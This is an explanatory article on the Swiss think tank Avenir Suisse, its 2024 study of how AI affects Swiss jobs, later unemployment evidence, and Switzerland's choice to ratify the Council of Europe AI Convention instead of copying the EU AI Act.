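# Avenir Suisse and the debate over regulating artificial intelligence in Switzerland

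## What Avenir Suisse is and what Switzerland had to decide

Avenir Suisse is a think tank in Zurich that writes about Swiss economic and social policy from a liberal, pro-market standpoint. Companies and private donors fund its work. It published a study on how artificial intelligence affects Swiss jobs in November 2024, and has also addressed whether Switzerland should pass a single AI law like the European Union's or adapt its existing laws field by field. On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, decided to ratify an international treaty on AI and change Swiss law accordingly. Officials are now drafting the bill.

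### Founders, donors and leadership

Fourteen Swiss companies with international business founded Avenir Suisse in 1999, according to *Avenir Suisse*, a short profile by Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster. Swissinfo's *Think tank given credibility boost by choice of boss*, written shortly before the institute opened, counts 13 founders and names five: the reinsurer Swiss Re, the banks Credit Suisse and UBS, the drug company Novartis and the food company Nestlé. Avenir Suisse gives 1999 as its founding year in the legal notice on its website, but counts from 2000 in its 25th-anniversary self-portrait, *The Think Tank for Switzerland* (2025). The foundation probably legally existed before it had a director and staff.

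The number of donors has grown a good deal since then. According to Avenir Suisse's *Annual Report 2025*, 124 companies and private individuals supported the think tank that year. Six were new, and 33 existing members renewed their commitment. Its self-portrait of January 2025 put the number at over 140, and its director still gave a figure of around 140 a year later. The annual report is the safer source because it covers a completed year.

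A separate Support Foundation, founded in 2005, raises the money. According to Avenir Suisse's *Our Donors*, most donors commit for three to five years. In return they receive the publications and invitations to talks and round tables. The chief executives and chairs of the supporting companies also attend an annual dinner. The regular budget is CHF 5.5 million a year, which Avenir Suisse's *Annual Report 2024* projected as the average for 2024 to 2026. Staff cost CHF 3.65 million in 2025. Spending on outside contractors rose from about CHF 155,000 to CHF 826,000, largely because of the anniversary and its accompanying book, *Antifragile Switzerland*.

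According to Avenir Suisse's *About Us*, the foundation's 30-member Board of Trustees selects the director and all committee members, and approves the budget. A smaller management committee supervises operations and approves the thematic priorities. The program committee, made up of professors and chaired by the economist Reto Föllmi, advises the director on what to research and checks the methods.

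Avenir Suisse's director is Jürg Müller, an economist and former journalist at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, who took over in 2023. *Avenir Suisse setzt auf den Doppelpunkt* (2026), an October 2026 article in a Swiss communications trade magazine about the think tank's new corporate design and website, lists him as director, Michele Salvi as deputy director and Patrick Leisibach as co-head of research. Salvi, an economist who joined in 2024, is responsible for public finance and regulation, according to the announcement of his promotion (Avenir Suisse, 2025). Leisibach writes on immigration, among other things. Müller's article on whether AI will lead to mass unemployment appeared in Avenir Suisse's English-language newsletter, *Swiss Insights 1/2026* (2026).

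### How it works, and what "liberal" means

The newsletter's January 2026 issue also carried two pieces on immigration and one against a single national health insurer. AI is one of many subjects covered by Avenir Suisse's staff of about 30 in Zurich and Lausanne. They publish long studies, short analyses and commentary on the website, along with podcasts and videos. Avenir Suisse says it has released over 2,000 publications since its founding. Much of the staff's work is getting these noticed. In 2025 Avenir Suisse counted more than 1,700 articles and broadcasts in the media, across all its subjects, and 620,000 visits to its website.

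In Switzerland, as in most of continental Europe, "liberal" means favouring free markets, individual responsibility and a limited state, which may confuse American readers. The parties with the word in their names, the FDP (The Liberals) and the Green Liberals, are centre-right and centrist respectively. Müller gave his own definition in Avenir Suisse's *Taking Responsibility Is a Lifelong Task, Not a Given*, a January 2026 interview first published in the online magazine *Republik*. He said that being liberal means above all thinking "from the bottom up". In his view, each task belongs at the level that can best carry it out, so municipalities organise waste disposal, cantons run regional transport and the federal government runs the army. Institutions should give people a lot of freedom and expect a lot of responsibility in return.

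This definition supports decentralised AI rules over central ones less strongly than it might seem, because Müller also wants a state that follows general rules and procedures. In the same interview, Müller criticised the FDP for backing a reduced rate of value-added tax for hotels, since a carpenter or a graphic designer pays the full rate. A liberal could build on this objection to special treatment for one sector to argue for a single AI law that treats every industry alike.

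### Independence and its critics

Corporate funding drew criticism before the institute had published anything. Swissinfo reported at the time that critics saw it as merely an attempt by private enterprise to extend its influence over politics. Left-wing groups set up a rival body. Thomas Held, the first director, replied that the funders knew the project's success depended on the quality of its work, which in turn depended on its independence. Held had led student protests in 1968, which weakened the charge somewhat. But the funders wanted the institute to promote a liberal and pro-market approach. This set its general outlook from the start, and the dispute is about whether donors also influence particular findings.

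Avenir Suisse bases its claim to independence on its broad, long-term funding and on its rules. It accepts no commissioned research, has a scientific advisory board review its analyses, and, unlike interest groups and lobbies, takes no part in referendum campaigns or formal consultations on new laws. When *Republik* put it to Müller that the think tank's vision was mainly the one its large corporate donors wanted, Müller replied that a few large companies had founded it, but many small and medium-sized businesses now contribute.

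A broad donor base protects Avenir Suisse against any single donor, but less against an interest that most donors share, such as, plausibly, a wish for light regulation. Funding and research are also not completely separate. Thomas Lustgarten chairs the Support Foundation and holds one of the six seats on the management committee, which approves the thematic priorities, and the donors serve as a sounding board for projects. None of this is evidence that a donor has ever changed a text. The remark about hotels is weak evidence against donor influence, since hotels are a small part of Swiss business and a think tank risks little by annoying them.

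Avenir Suisse lists its donors but does not note which of them sell or use AI. None of the five founding companies that Swissinfo named has AI as its main product. But banks, insurers and drug companies use it heavily, and most of Avenir Suisse's 124 donors, which come from every part of the economy, probably do too. Those donors would bear part of the cost of new duties on users of AI. This is relevant when weighing Avenir Suisse's arguments on regulation, but it does not settle whether the arguments are right.

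The promise to stay out of consultations also leaves Avenir Suisse other ways to influence policy. In *Think Tanks and Vested Interests in Swiss Policy Making*, Steffen and Linder (2006) drew on a then recent case to conclude that think tanks can use the same channels as vested interests. Avenir Suisse counts it as a success when politicians take up its proposals, and it listed several such successes for 2025, among them a "deletion week" for cutting red tape. Jérôme Cosandey, its deputy director for around seven years, moved to the federal administration in 2025 to head the Labour Directorate at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, the federal office for economic policy. Because of the promise, Avenir Suisse will file no official opinion when the AI bill goes out for comment, but business associations such as economiesuisse, a separate body with its own positions, are free to do so.

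### How Switzerland makes a law

Most federal laws begin with the Federal Council, which instructs one of its ministries to write a preliminary draft. It then sends the draft to the 26 cantons, the political parties and interest groups for comment. Anyone else may also comment during this consultation (*Vernehmlassung*), which normally lasts at least three months. The Federal Council then either drops the draft or revises it and sends a bill to parliament. Both chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, must pass the same text.

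Even then, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and if they succeed, the voters decide. The consultation carries so much weight because a strong objection that the government ignores at that stage may come up again in a referendum. The possibility of a referendum also slows legislation, and several years can pass between the first draft and a law in force. Treaties follow a similar path. The Federal Council signs them, but it needs parliament's approval to ratify important ones, and voters can demand a referendum on some of those as well.

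### The two European texts

Two documents from outside the country shaped the Swiss debate. The first is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which covers AI in all sectors and sets duties for developers and users according to how risky the use is. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" uses, lighter ones on uses such as chatbots, and hardly any on most other software. Switzerland is not an EU member and does not have to copy the Act, but the Act applies to Swiss companies when they sell AI systems in the EU or when people there use the output.

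The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that includes Switzerland and is separate from the EU, adopted the AI Convention in May 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that their public authorities, and private companies acting for them, use AI in keeping with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks of AI in the rest of the private sector, but each state may choose how. The Convention therefore leaves open what kind of law should put it into effect, and Swiss opinion is divided on that question.

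### One law or many: the case of the job applicant

Horizontal regulation means one law that covers AI in all sectors, as the EU AI Act does. Sectoral regulation instead means amending existing laws for each field, such as health, finance or transport.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications and buys a program that ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20, and the other 380 applicants get a standard rejection. The program learned its ranking from the company's past hires, and it marks down people with career gaps, most of whom are women.

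This is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, which lists recruitment as one. Most of the work falls on the developer before the sale. The developer must assess the risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the program so that a human can oversee it, then declare that it meets the requirements and enter it in an EU database. The employer must assign a competent person to supervise the program and must tell applicants about its use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the program played in the decision. National authorities enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Failing to check for bias is itself a breach, so the developer can be fined without an applicant having to prove anything.

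Switzerland places no special duties on those who use the program because it is AI, so the applicant has to rely on laws that parliament wrote for other purposes. Under the Data Protection Act, an employer that leaves a decision with serious consequences entirely to a machine must generally say so and let the person ask for a human to review it. The 380 could probably rely on this, but probably not if a recruiter had glanced at each rejection before it went out. The Gender Equality Act forbids discrimination by sex in hiring, and a rejected woman can demand written reasons. But the law makes proof easier for employees only in matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal, not in hiring, so she would have to show how the ranking worked without access to the program.

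A legislature that takes the sectoral route would repair these laws one at a time. It could ease the burden of proof when software has sorted the applicants, for instance, or require employers to disclose the software even where a human signs off. Courts and lawyers already know the statutes, and a company that uses AI to sort its spare parts would never notice the change. (The word "sectoral" is a little loose here. The Data Protection Act applies in every industry; it simply is not a law about AI.)

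The method works only if there is an existing law to amend. Suppose the program marks applicants down for a foreign surname rather than a career gap. Switzerland has no general statute against discrimination by private employers, so parliament would have to write a new rule to cover these applicants and decide whether it should apply only to software or also to human recruiters.

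## November 2024: Avenir Suisse's study of AI and Swiss jobs

Hiring software can keep people out of a job, but AI can also do the job itself. On 1 November 2024 Avenir Suisse published an analysis of which Swiss occupations AI is likely to support and which it may replace. Schnell and Salvi (2024), in *Zukunftssichere Berufe?* ("Future-proof occupations?"), described AI as it stood at the time. Chatbots wrote grammatical but often bland text, in their view, and the scientific information they gave was often short on accuracy and depth. (Marco Salvi, the co-author, is not Michele Salvi, the present deputy director.)

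At the time, most of the evidence on productivity came from case studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that a chat assistant helped customer service agents at a large American company handle 14 percent more enquiries on average, and 34 percent more among novices and low-skilled agents. Schnell and Salvi cite the study but give 34 percent as the gain for agents in general. Other researchers had found similar gains among weaker management consultants. Schnell and Salvi thought such results too specific to generalise, so they scored every occupation in the Swiss labour market instead. They warned that no model can reliably predict how a technology will change an economy, and that theirs gives a rough picture at best.

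### Two scores for each occupation

Exposure is a score for how far AI can perform the abilities that an occupation needs. Schnell and Salvi took it from Felten, Raj and Seamans, three American researchers who published it in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists 52 abilities, such as near vision and oral expression, and rates how important each one is to each occupation. Felten and colleagues judged how far AI applications such as image recognition overlap with each ability. For each occupation, they then weighted the overlaps by the importance of the abilities and added up the results. A high score means AI affects much of the job, for better or worse.

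Complementarity is a score for how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation rather than replace them. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built it in 2023, also from O*NET. They picked 11 of the 57 working conditions in the database and sorted them into five groups: communication, responsibility, physical surroundings, how critical the decisions are, and routine. The score is the average of six numbers, one for each group and one for the education, training and experience the job requires. Jobs score high if mistakes are dangerous, or if the work involves dealing with people face to face or follows no fixed pattern.

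Required education is one of the six components, so occupations that employ graduates start with an advantage, and the finding that graduates gain from AI partly follows from the method. Some of the other components depend on what people will allow a machine to do as well as on what it can do. Schnell and Salvi acknowledge that society may not want to hand sensitive decisions over to AI completely "yet". A law that requires human supervision could keep a job in the supported group even after the software can work without it.

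The study's example compares air traffic controllers with pilots. Controllers need clear speech and good hearing and eyesight. Image recognition could make aircraft easier to spot, and speech recognition could keep a written log of radio traffic, so controllers have an exposure of 0.83, against 0.56 for pilots. Pilots score higher on complementarity, at 0.73 against 0.58, because they carry more responsibility and more of their work depends on circumstances. AI therefore overlaps more with the controller's job and is somewhat less likely to leave a human in charge of that job.

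Schnell and Salvi applied both scores to the 2022 Swiss Labour Force Survey, which covers about 100,000 people, and split each score at its median to form four groups.

| Group | Exposure | Complementarity | Example | Share of men | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | High | High | Judges and lawyers | 23% | 21% |
| Favoured | Low | High | Police officers | 28% | 20% |
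| Endangered | High | Low | Call-centre staff | 24% | 27% |
| Little affected | Low | Low | Hairdressers | 25% | 32% |

A small difference in a score can put an occupation in a very different group. Air traffic controllers would be among those who gain if the median for complementarity were 0.57, but endangered if it were 0.59.

### Managers, office workers and graduates

In the study, about 90 percent of managers are in the group that gains from AI, while 80 percent of office workers, about 490,000 people, are in the endangered group. Around 380,000 of these office workers are generalists with no specialist field. The endangered group also includes certain technical and academic occupations, such as IT technicians and business specialists, and totals more than a million people.

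A degree helps but does not guarantee safety. Half of all graduates are in the group that gains from AI, but a quarter are endangered, as are about a third of people with a higher vocational qualification. Among people whose education ended with compulsory school, 59 percent are little affected. The median hourly wage is CHF 52 in the group that gains, compared with CHF 38 for the whole workforce, but 36 percent of the best-paid workers are endangered.

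Women appear to be worse off than men, but the gap in the endangered group is only three percentage points. Most of the difference is among people with low exposure, where men more often work in the favoured occupations and women in the little-affected ones. Schnell and Salvi expect the gap to narrow because younger women increasingly choose fields where they compete less with AI.

In public administration, 30 percent of employees gain, 20 percent are favoured and 40 percent are endangered. Schnell and Salvi welcome the possible savings, which could slow the growth of government employment or free staff for private companies. They also see AI as a remedy for labour shortages. In 2023, 42 percent of finance and insurance companies and 48 percent of information and communication companies had trouble finding staff. More than half of the workers in these two industries are in the endangered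 group.

In an endnote, Schnell and Salvi add a caveat about the million endangered workers. They split both scores at the median, so, unsurprisingly, about 25 percent of workers end up in each group. The split puts roughly half the workforce above the line for exposure however capable AI is, and the groups would be the same size if every occupation had scored twice as high. The study can therefore indicate which occupations are more at risk than others, but not how many people will lose their jobs. They also stress that being in the endangered group does not mean AI will automatically replace someone.

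A later IMF paper shows how much the results depend on the cutoffs. Emeksiz (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Switzerland's Labor Market*, applied the same two scores to 2023 data and also split them at medians. There, 68 percent of Swiss workers came out as highly exposed, so the median can hardly be that of the Swiss workforce. About a quarter were again highly exposed with little complementarity, but women gained more than men, the opposite of Avenir Suisse's finding. Doctors may help explain the difference. In Avenir Suisse's study their exposure is almost exactly average, which leaves them just outside the group that gains, whereas Emeksiz counts health professionals as highly exposed, and many women work in health care. Because the two results conflict, it would be unwise to base any policy for women on either.

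### Training, taxes and the labour market

Schnell and Salvi's recommendations concern workers and taxes, not AI law. The most contentious is probably that further training should remain a private matter. They argue that compulsory schooling benefits the whole economy, while the gains from later training go mainly to the people who take it. They therefore do not consider state funding a priority, and think trade and professional associations should work out what their members need to learn. Young people already seem to be reacting. The share of prospective apprentices interested in the commercial apprenticeship, the usual way into office work, fell from about 21 percent to 17 percent in spring 2024.

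This reasoning is weakest for people who are about to lose their jobs. If a clerk retrains and finds work, the unemployment insurance saves money, so the public benefits too. Employers also have a reason to train too little, because a competitor can hire away the person they trained. And the people who most need courses may not take them. By the study's own figures, 32 percent of people with a tertiary qualification attended at least four courses a year, compared with 21 percent of those whose education ended at upper secondary level, which includes most apprenticeships. Emeksiz recommends affordable mid-career training but does not say who should pay for it.

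Schnell and Salvi expected calls for a special tax on AI, since most of those who gain from the technology are already well paid. One of their three arguments against such a tax is that nobody can say where AI ends and ordinary technical progress begins, so parliament would have to keep rewriting it. This argument is hard to rebut, because a spreadsheet with an AI function could count as either.

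They also argue that a tax on the most productive equipment would steer companies towards worse technology and so reduce growth and wages. This argument is less convincing because the tax system already favours software a little, since employers pay social security contributions on a clerk's wages but not on a software licence. Finally, they argue that companies already pay tax on the profits they earn with AI, so a special tax would burden them twice. This is true of the Swiss companies that use AI, some of which fund Avenir Suisse. But much of the profit from selling AI goes to American developers, and Switzerland probably taxes little of that. The case against a special tax is good, mainly because of the problem of definition, but it leaves open how to replace the revenue if AI shifts a lot of income from wages to profits.

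The final recommendation is to rely on a flexible labour market. Around 16 percent of Swiss jobs disappear each year, and more are created. Between 2002 and 2022, people started about 14.5 million jobs and 13.7 million ended, a net gain of some 800,000. *Erfolgreicher Arbeitsmarkt* (Minsch and Scheidegger, 2025), written for the business association economiesuisse, makes a similar case. An economy with this much turnover can absorb large losses in a single occupation, but these totals don't show whether a 55-year-old bookkeeper finds comparable work. Schnell and Salvi also want to make it easier to move between vocational paths and to combine work with a family, mainly to improve women's position.

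### What has happened to unemployment

By the time Müller's article on mass unemployment appeared in January 2026, Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025) had used Swiss data to examine what happened to occupations exposed to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their study for the KOF economic institute at ETH Zurich, *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, drew on the official register of the unemployed and nearly all Swiss online job advertisements, up to August 2025.

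They measured exposure by tasks, whereas Avenir Suisse's study used abilities. A task counts fully if a language model alone can at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would need additional software or other technology. An occupation with ten tasks scores 0.6 if four count fully, four count half and two don't count. Application programmers score 0.94, and cleaners score almost zero.

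Kläui and Siegenthaler then sorted occupations into three bands, each with about a third of the unemployed, and compared the most exposed band with the least exposed. An economic shock that hits both bands equally does not affect the comparison. Unemployment in the two bands followed similar trends for 12 years, then diverged after autumn 2022. By the last year of data, unemployment among people aged 20 to 49 had risen about 27 percent more in the most exposed occupations. The effect was somewhat smaller for people over 50. In all, the most exposed band had about 7,400 more unemployed people than the least exposed. In Netzwoche's *Die Arbeitslosigkeit steigt* (2026), Siegenthaler put the difference in growth at up to 30 percent in July 2026.

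Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations fell 38 percent relative to the least exposed. Kläui and Siegenthaler advise caution about the size of this effect, because the same occupations also fell behind in 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

The study supports part of Avenir Suisse's picture. Programmers, software developers and systems analysts, who belong to the IT specialists Schnell and Salvi had considered endangered, had some of the steepest increases in unemployment. General office workers, whom Schnell and Salvi had also singled out, did better than expected. The difference from low-exposure occupations was small, and in some administrative and sales occupations it was negative. Advertisements for sales, administrative and commercial jobs, however, fell by 20 percent in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market*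 (2026), a page on kmu.admin.ch, the federal portal for small businesses. Employers may not be replacing people who leave, which would reduce hiring before it raised unemployment. But office work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. The number of people in administrative and office jobs fell by almost 7 percent between 2010 and 2024, according to the staffing company Adecco Group.

The two studies disagree about age. Schnell and Salvi found that it made little difference, but their method could hardly have shown a difference within an occupation, because it gives a 25-year-old clerk and a 60-year-old clerk the same score. When companies stop hiring, young people suffer first because more of them are looking for work.

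The KOF study also casts some doubt on the idea that workers are safe if AI supports them. In a separate test, Kläui and Siegenthaler used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Unemployment rose 16.8 percent more in occupations with many such tasks than in those with few. It also rose where people worked together with the chatbot, and most of all where they asked it to check or refine their own work. If AI helps each employee get more done, an employer may need fewer employees. This is not a direct test of Avenir Suisse's complementarity score, which describes jobs rather than how people use a chatbot. Kläui and Siegenthaler also note that the benefits may come later or in other occupations.

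None of these figures estimates AI's effect on total employment. Job gains elsewhere could offset losses in the exposed occupations, and Swiss employment grew by 7.4 percent between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025. Something other than AI may also have hurt the exposed occupations in particular. Swissinfo lists American tariffs, the strong franc and Credit Suisse's merger with UBS among the other causes of higher unemployment. The tariffs came in 2025, too late to have opened the gap. The merger is a more plausible cause, since it happened in 2023 and banks employ many IT and office workers. Even so, the timing and the long parallel trend make it likely that AI is part of the explanation.

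### economiesuisse's reply

In the summer of 2026 the debate turned to people starting their careers. The recruitment site jobs.ch had analysed 7.3 million job advertisements and found just under a third fewer for career starters in 2025 than in the average year before generative AI, according to The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters*. A newspaper column by economiesuisse on 16 July, *KI vernichtet Jobs?* (2026), called the claim that AI destroys jobs a crumbling myth. economiesuisse accepted that the fall in advertisements was real but attributed most of it to the economy.

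The column relies on an American study by Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software, and Revelio Labs, which compiles employment data. They linked the AI spending of more than 21,000 US companies to their staff numbers. Companies that used AI intensively increased employment by around 10 percent in the two years after adoption, and entry-level jobs by around 12 percent. The growth began after six to twelve months. Companies that only bought a ChatGPT subscription saw no such effect.

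This is useful evidence against the claim that companies adopt AI mainly to cut staff, but it does not show that AI creates jobs overall. Companies with good prospects are more likely to invest heavily in AI and might have grown anyway, although the delay is slight evidence against this. AI-intensive companies may also grow at the expense of others. Kläui and Siegenthaler give the example of a secretary who uses a chatbot for small marketing tasks that used to go to an agency. The secretary's employer may well expand, but the agency loses the work. So AI-intensive companies can hire more people while unemployment rises in exposed occupations.

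economiesuisse is on firmer ground in warning against blaming AI for the whole fall in entry-level advertisements, since jobs.ch itself acknowledges that the economy played a part. But the column gives no estimate of how large that part was, and it does not mention the KOF study, whose comparison between occupations removes the effect of a general downturn.

Companies report modest effects so far. In the consultancy EY's survey *Artificial intelligence widely established in Swiss companies* (2026), about 7 percent said they had cut jobs because of AI. Around a fifth of the companies the Swiss National Bank spoke to in early 2026 said they needed fewer staff because of AI, though usually only slightly fewer, according to Swissinfo. Many expected the cuts to come in the next few years.

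## February 2025 to December 2026: the Federal Council's decision and the bill that follows from it

The Federal Council began examining whether AI needed new law almost a year before Avenir Suisse published its jobs study. On 22 November 2023, it gave two ministries until the end of 2024 to set out possible approaches. It left the outcome open, but the approaches had to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with the EU AI Act and the AI Convention. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) led the work with the foreign ministry's Europe Division, and about 25 federal agencies contributed. OFCOM published the resulting report, *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), on the day of the Federal Council's decision.

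In 2019 a federal working group had found existing law sufficient in principle. The overview expressed less confidence in existing law, partly because of a survey of federal agencies. In spring 2024 OFCOM asked 66 of them about AI rules in their fields, and 41 replied. Most of these thought a purely sectoral approach was not enough. They feared that some sectors would get rules much later than others, that the rules would contradict each other, and that every office would need its own AI expertise. These agencies would write the sectoral rules, so their doubts deserve some weight. But 25 agencies did not reply, and support for a general approach was lukewarm, with 80 percent of those who replied saying it did "not seem out of place".

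### The options

One option was to carry on as before. Each agency would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, and Switzerland would not ratify the Convention. OFCOM expected this to cost the state least and to leave companies the most freedom. It also expected gaps and contradictions in the law on questions that arise in every sector, such as how people can find out why a program decided against them. That could leave fundamental rights poorly protected and damage public trust in AI.

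Another option was to ratify the Convention and add general rules where it requires them, while the sectoral work continued. Swiss protection would then match the international standard, and the federal government would coordinate its agencies. OFCOM sketched a narrow and a wide version, with examples of what each might contain.

| Subject | Narrow implementation | Wide implementation |
| --- | --- | --- |
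| Public register of AI systems | Systems the state uses | Private systems as well |
| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a few private ones | More companies, in more detail, perhaps with official confirmation |
| Discrimination | Some further measures, but no extension of fundamental rights | Stronger protection against private discrimination |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, with powers to investigate | Powers to issue decisions or penalties as well |
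| Coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The narrow version spares companies most of the new duties and costs them less than the wide version, but it protects people less fully, covering only the essentials.

The most far-reaching option was to ratify the Convention and also regulate AI systems as products, as the EU does, probably in a separate law. Swiss risk levels and bans would have to mirror those of the EU AI Act. Exports to the EU could become easier, but only if the EU agreed to recognise Swiss assessments. Companies that sell only in Switzerland would take on duties they could otherwise avoid, and imports from countries without similar rules could face new barriers.

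OFCOM could not estimate what any of this would cost. For the EU model it borrowed figures from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put compliance costs at up to 4 to 5 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, and conformity assessment at a further 2 to 5 percent. A company investing €1 million would therefore pay up to about €100,000. The Commission made this estimate before the Act had its final text, so it is a rough guide at best. Companies that already sell in the EU have to bear these costs anyway, so the extra burden would fall on those that do not. OFCOM had no way to estimate how many Swiss products with AI are sold only in Switzerland.

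### What the Federal Council decided

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention without copying the EU AI Act. Changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's information page. General rules will cover only key areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures will supplement the legislation. The Federal Council aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, safeguard fundamental rights, "including economic freedom", and increase public trust in AI.

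These aims do not determine how strict the bill should be. Economic freedom is a constitutional right in Switzerland, so a company can cite the second aim against a burdensome duty, and an applicant can cite it in favour of one. The preference for sectoral changes and voluntary measures suggests the narrow version, but the decision did not set the duties of private companies. Some of the new rules will apply in every industry, so the approach is not purely sectoral, although people often describe it that way.

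### What the AI Convention requires

Switzerland chaired the 57-country negotiations on the Convention. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. A program that ranks job applicants counts as an AI system under the Convention, which defines one broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

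The Convention requires states to follow principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection and reliability throughout the life of an AI system. People whose rights an AI system affects must have legal remedies and procedural safeguards. States also need a way to assess risks and impacts, and a body that oversees compliance. The measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. Each state must examine whether it needs bans or moratoria, since the Convention itself lists no banned uses. The Convention does not cover national defence or most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

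States have more freedom over private companies than over public authorities, but each must file a declaration explaining how it will address the risks in the private sector. The Federal Office of Justice, which wrote the legal analysis behind the overview, concluded that Switzerland would have to cover private companies only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. They usually have this effect through a statute such as the Gender Equality Act, which applies the constitutional ban on sex discrimination to private employment.

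A woman rejected for a job after the program marked her down for a career gap can probably rely on the Convention, because a statute already protects her against the employer. No comparable statute protects an applicant with a foreign surname, and a narrow implementation might not create one. Even a narrow implementation could help both applicants, though, because OFCOM suggested extending the duty to inform people about fully automated decisions to partly automated ones. An employer could then no longer avoid the duty by having a recruiter glance at each rejection.

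The legal analysis found that Swiss law does enough to protect democratic processes and ensure public consultation on important AI questions, but falls short on transparency, remedies, procedural safeguards and the conditions for safe innovation. It has hardly any rules requiring a general assessment of an AI system's risks and impacts, or providing effective oversight of the Convention's obligations. The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment only for the handling of personal data. In the office's view, voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough to close these gaps.

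The analysis found less need for change in other areas of law. Liability law and criminal law mostly work for AI because their rules do not depend on a particular technology. Copyright is the main exception, since it is disputed whether a developer needs permission to train a model on protected works.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a company in Zurich

If a company in Zurich develops the applicant-ranking program and sells it to an employer in Munich, it has the same high-risk duties under the EU AI Act as a German developer. The Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

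The company can assess the compliance of its hiring software itself, without an outside testing body. But because it is based outside the EU, it must appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the documents available and deals with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Act implementing EU Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* lists the Federal Network Agency as the main supervisor in Germany under the government's bill. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) records parliament's June 2026 decision on that bill. If the software breaks the rules, the authorities can order the company to take it off the market.

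The Act would still apply if the software stayed in Zurich and the employer in Munich sent its applications there and received only the ranking, because someone in the EU would be using the output. It would not apply if the employer and the job were both in Switzerland.

A company with customers in both countries may well sell them the same version. Swiss applicants would then benefit from the bias checks without any Swiss law, but they still could not demand the explanation to which the Act entitles applicants in Munich. The Act's influence on Swiss products is therefore only a partial substitute for Swiss rules.

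### The EU's revised timetable

The Act's duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, by a year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

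| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
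| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into regulated products |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Authorities presume that a company following an official standard complies with the Act, so the company doesn't have to work out for itself what adequate data quality means, for example. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. The Zurich company has more time, but this will help it much less if the other standards are late too.

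The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amendment, also lightens some duties. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the EU had reserved for the very smallest. Companies must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to guarantee that they know enough about it. The core duties for high-risk systems remain.

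The delay also affects the Swiss debate, because some companies had urged the government to wait to see how EU member states applied the Act. The high-risk rules will still be months from taking effect when the Swiss consultation opens in spring 2027, so there will be almost no practical experience of them to draw on.

### What mutual recognition would add

Manufacturers also face a problem because the mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU does not cover the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under the agreement, a Swiss body can test a lift and the manufacturer can sell it in the EU without a second test or a representative there. The agreement covers 20 product sectors and around two thirds of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU. OFCOM counted 12 sectors that the Act affects, including lifts, toys, medical devices and machinery. It expected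 manufacturers in these sectors whose products contained high-risk AI to need an additional assessment by an EU body, a representative in the EU and the importer's address on the packaging.

The amendment has reduced this problem. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the product requires outside assessment. The EU has now narrowed "safety component" to exclude software that only improves convenience or performance. A program that shortens waiting times for a lift is therefore not high-risk, while one that stops the doors closing on a passenger probably is.

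The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. According to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The EU has thus itself moved from horizontal to sectoral regulation for one large industry. Swiss machine makers gain less than this suggests, because they still depend on the EU recognising Swiss assessments under the revised machinery rules, and OFCOM had warned that the EU might stop recognising them.

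Switzerland adopted medical device rules equivalent to the EU's new ones, but the EU refused to update the mutual recognition agreement because talks on the wider relationship had stalled. Since May 2021 Swiss manufacturers have needed a representative in the EU and an assessment by an EU body. Copying the AI Act in 2025 would likewise not have secured easier access to the EU market, which was the main economic argument for doing so.

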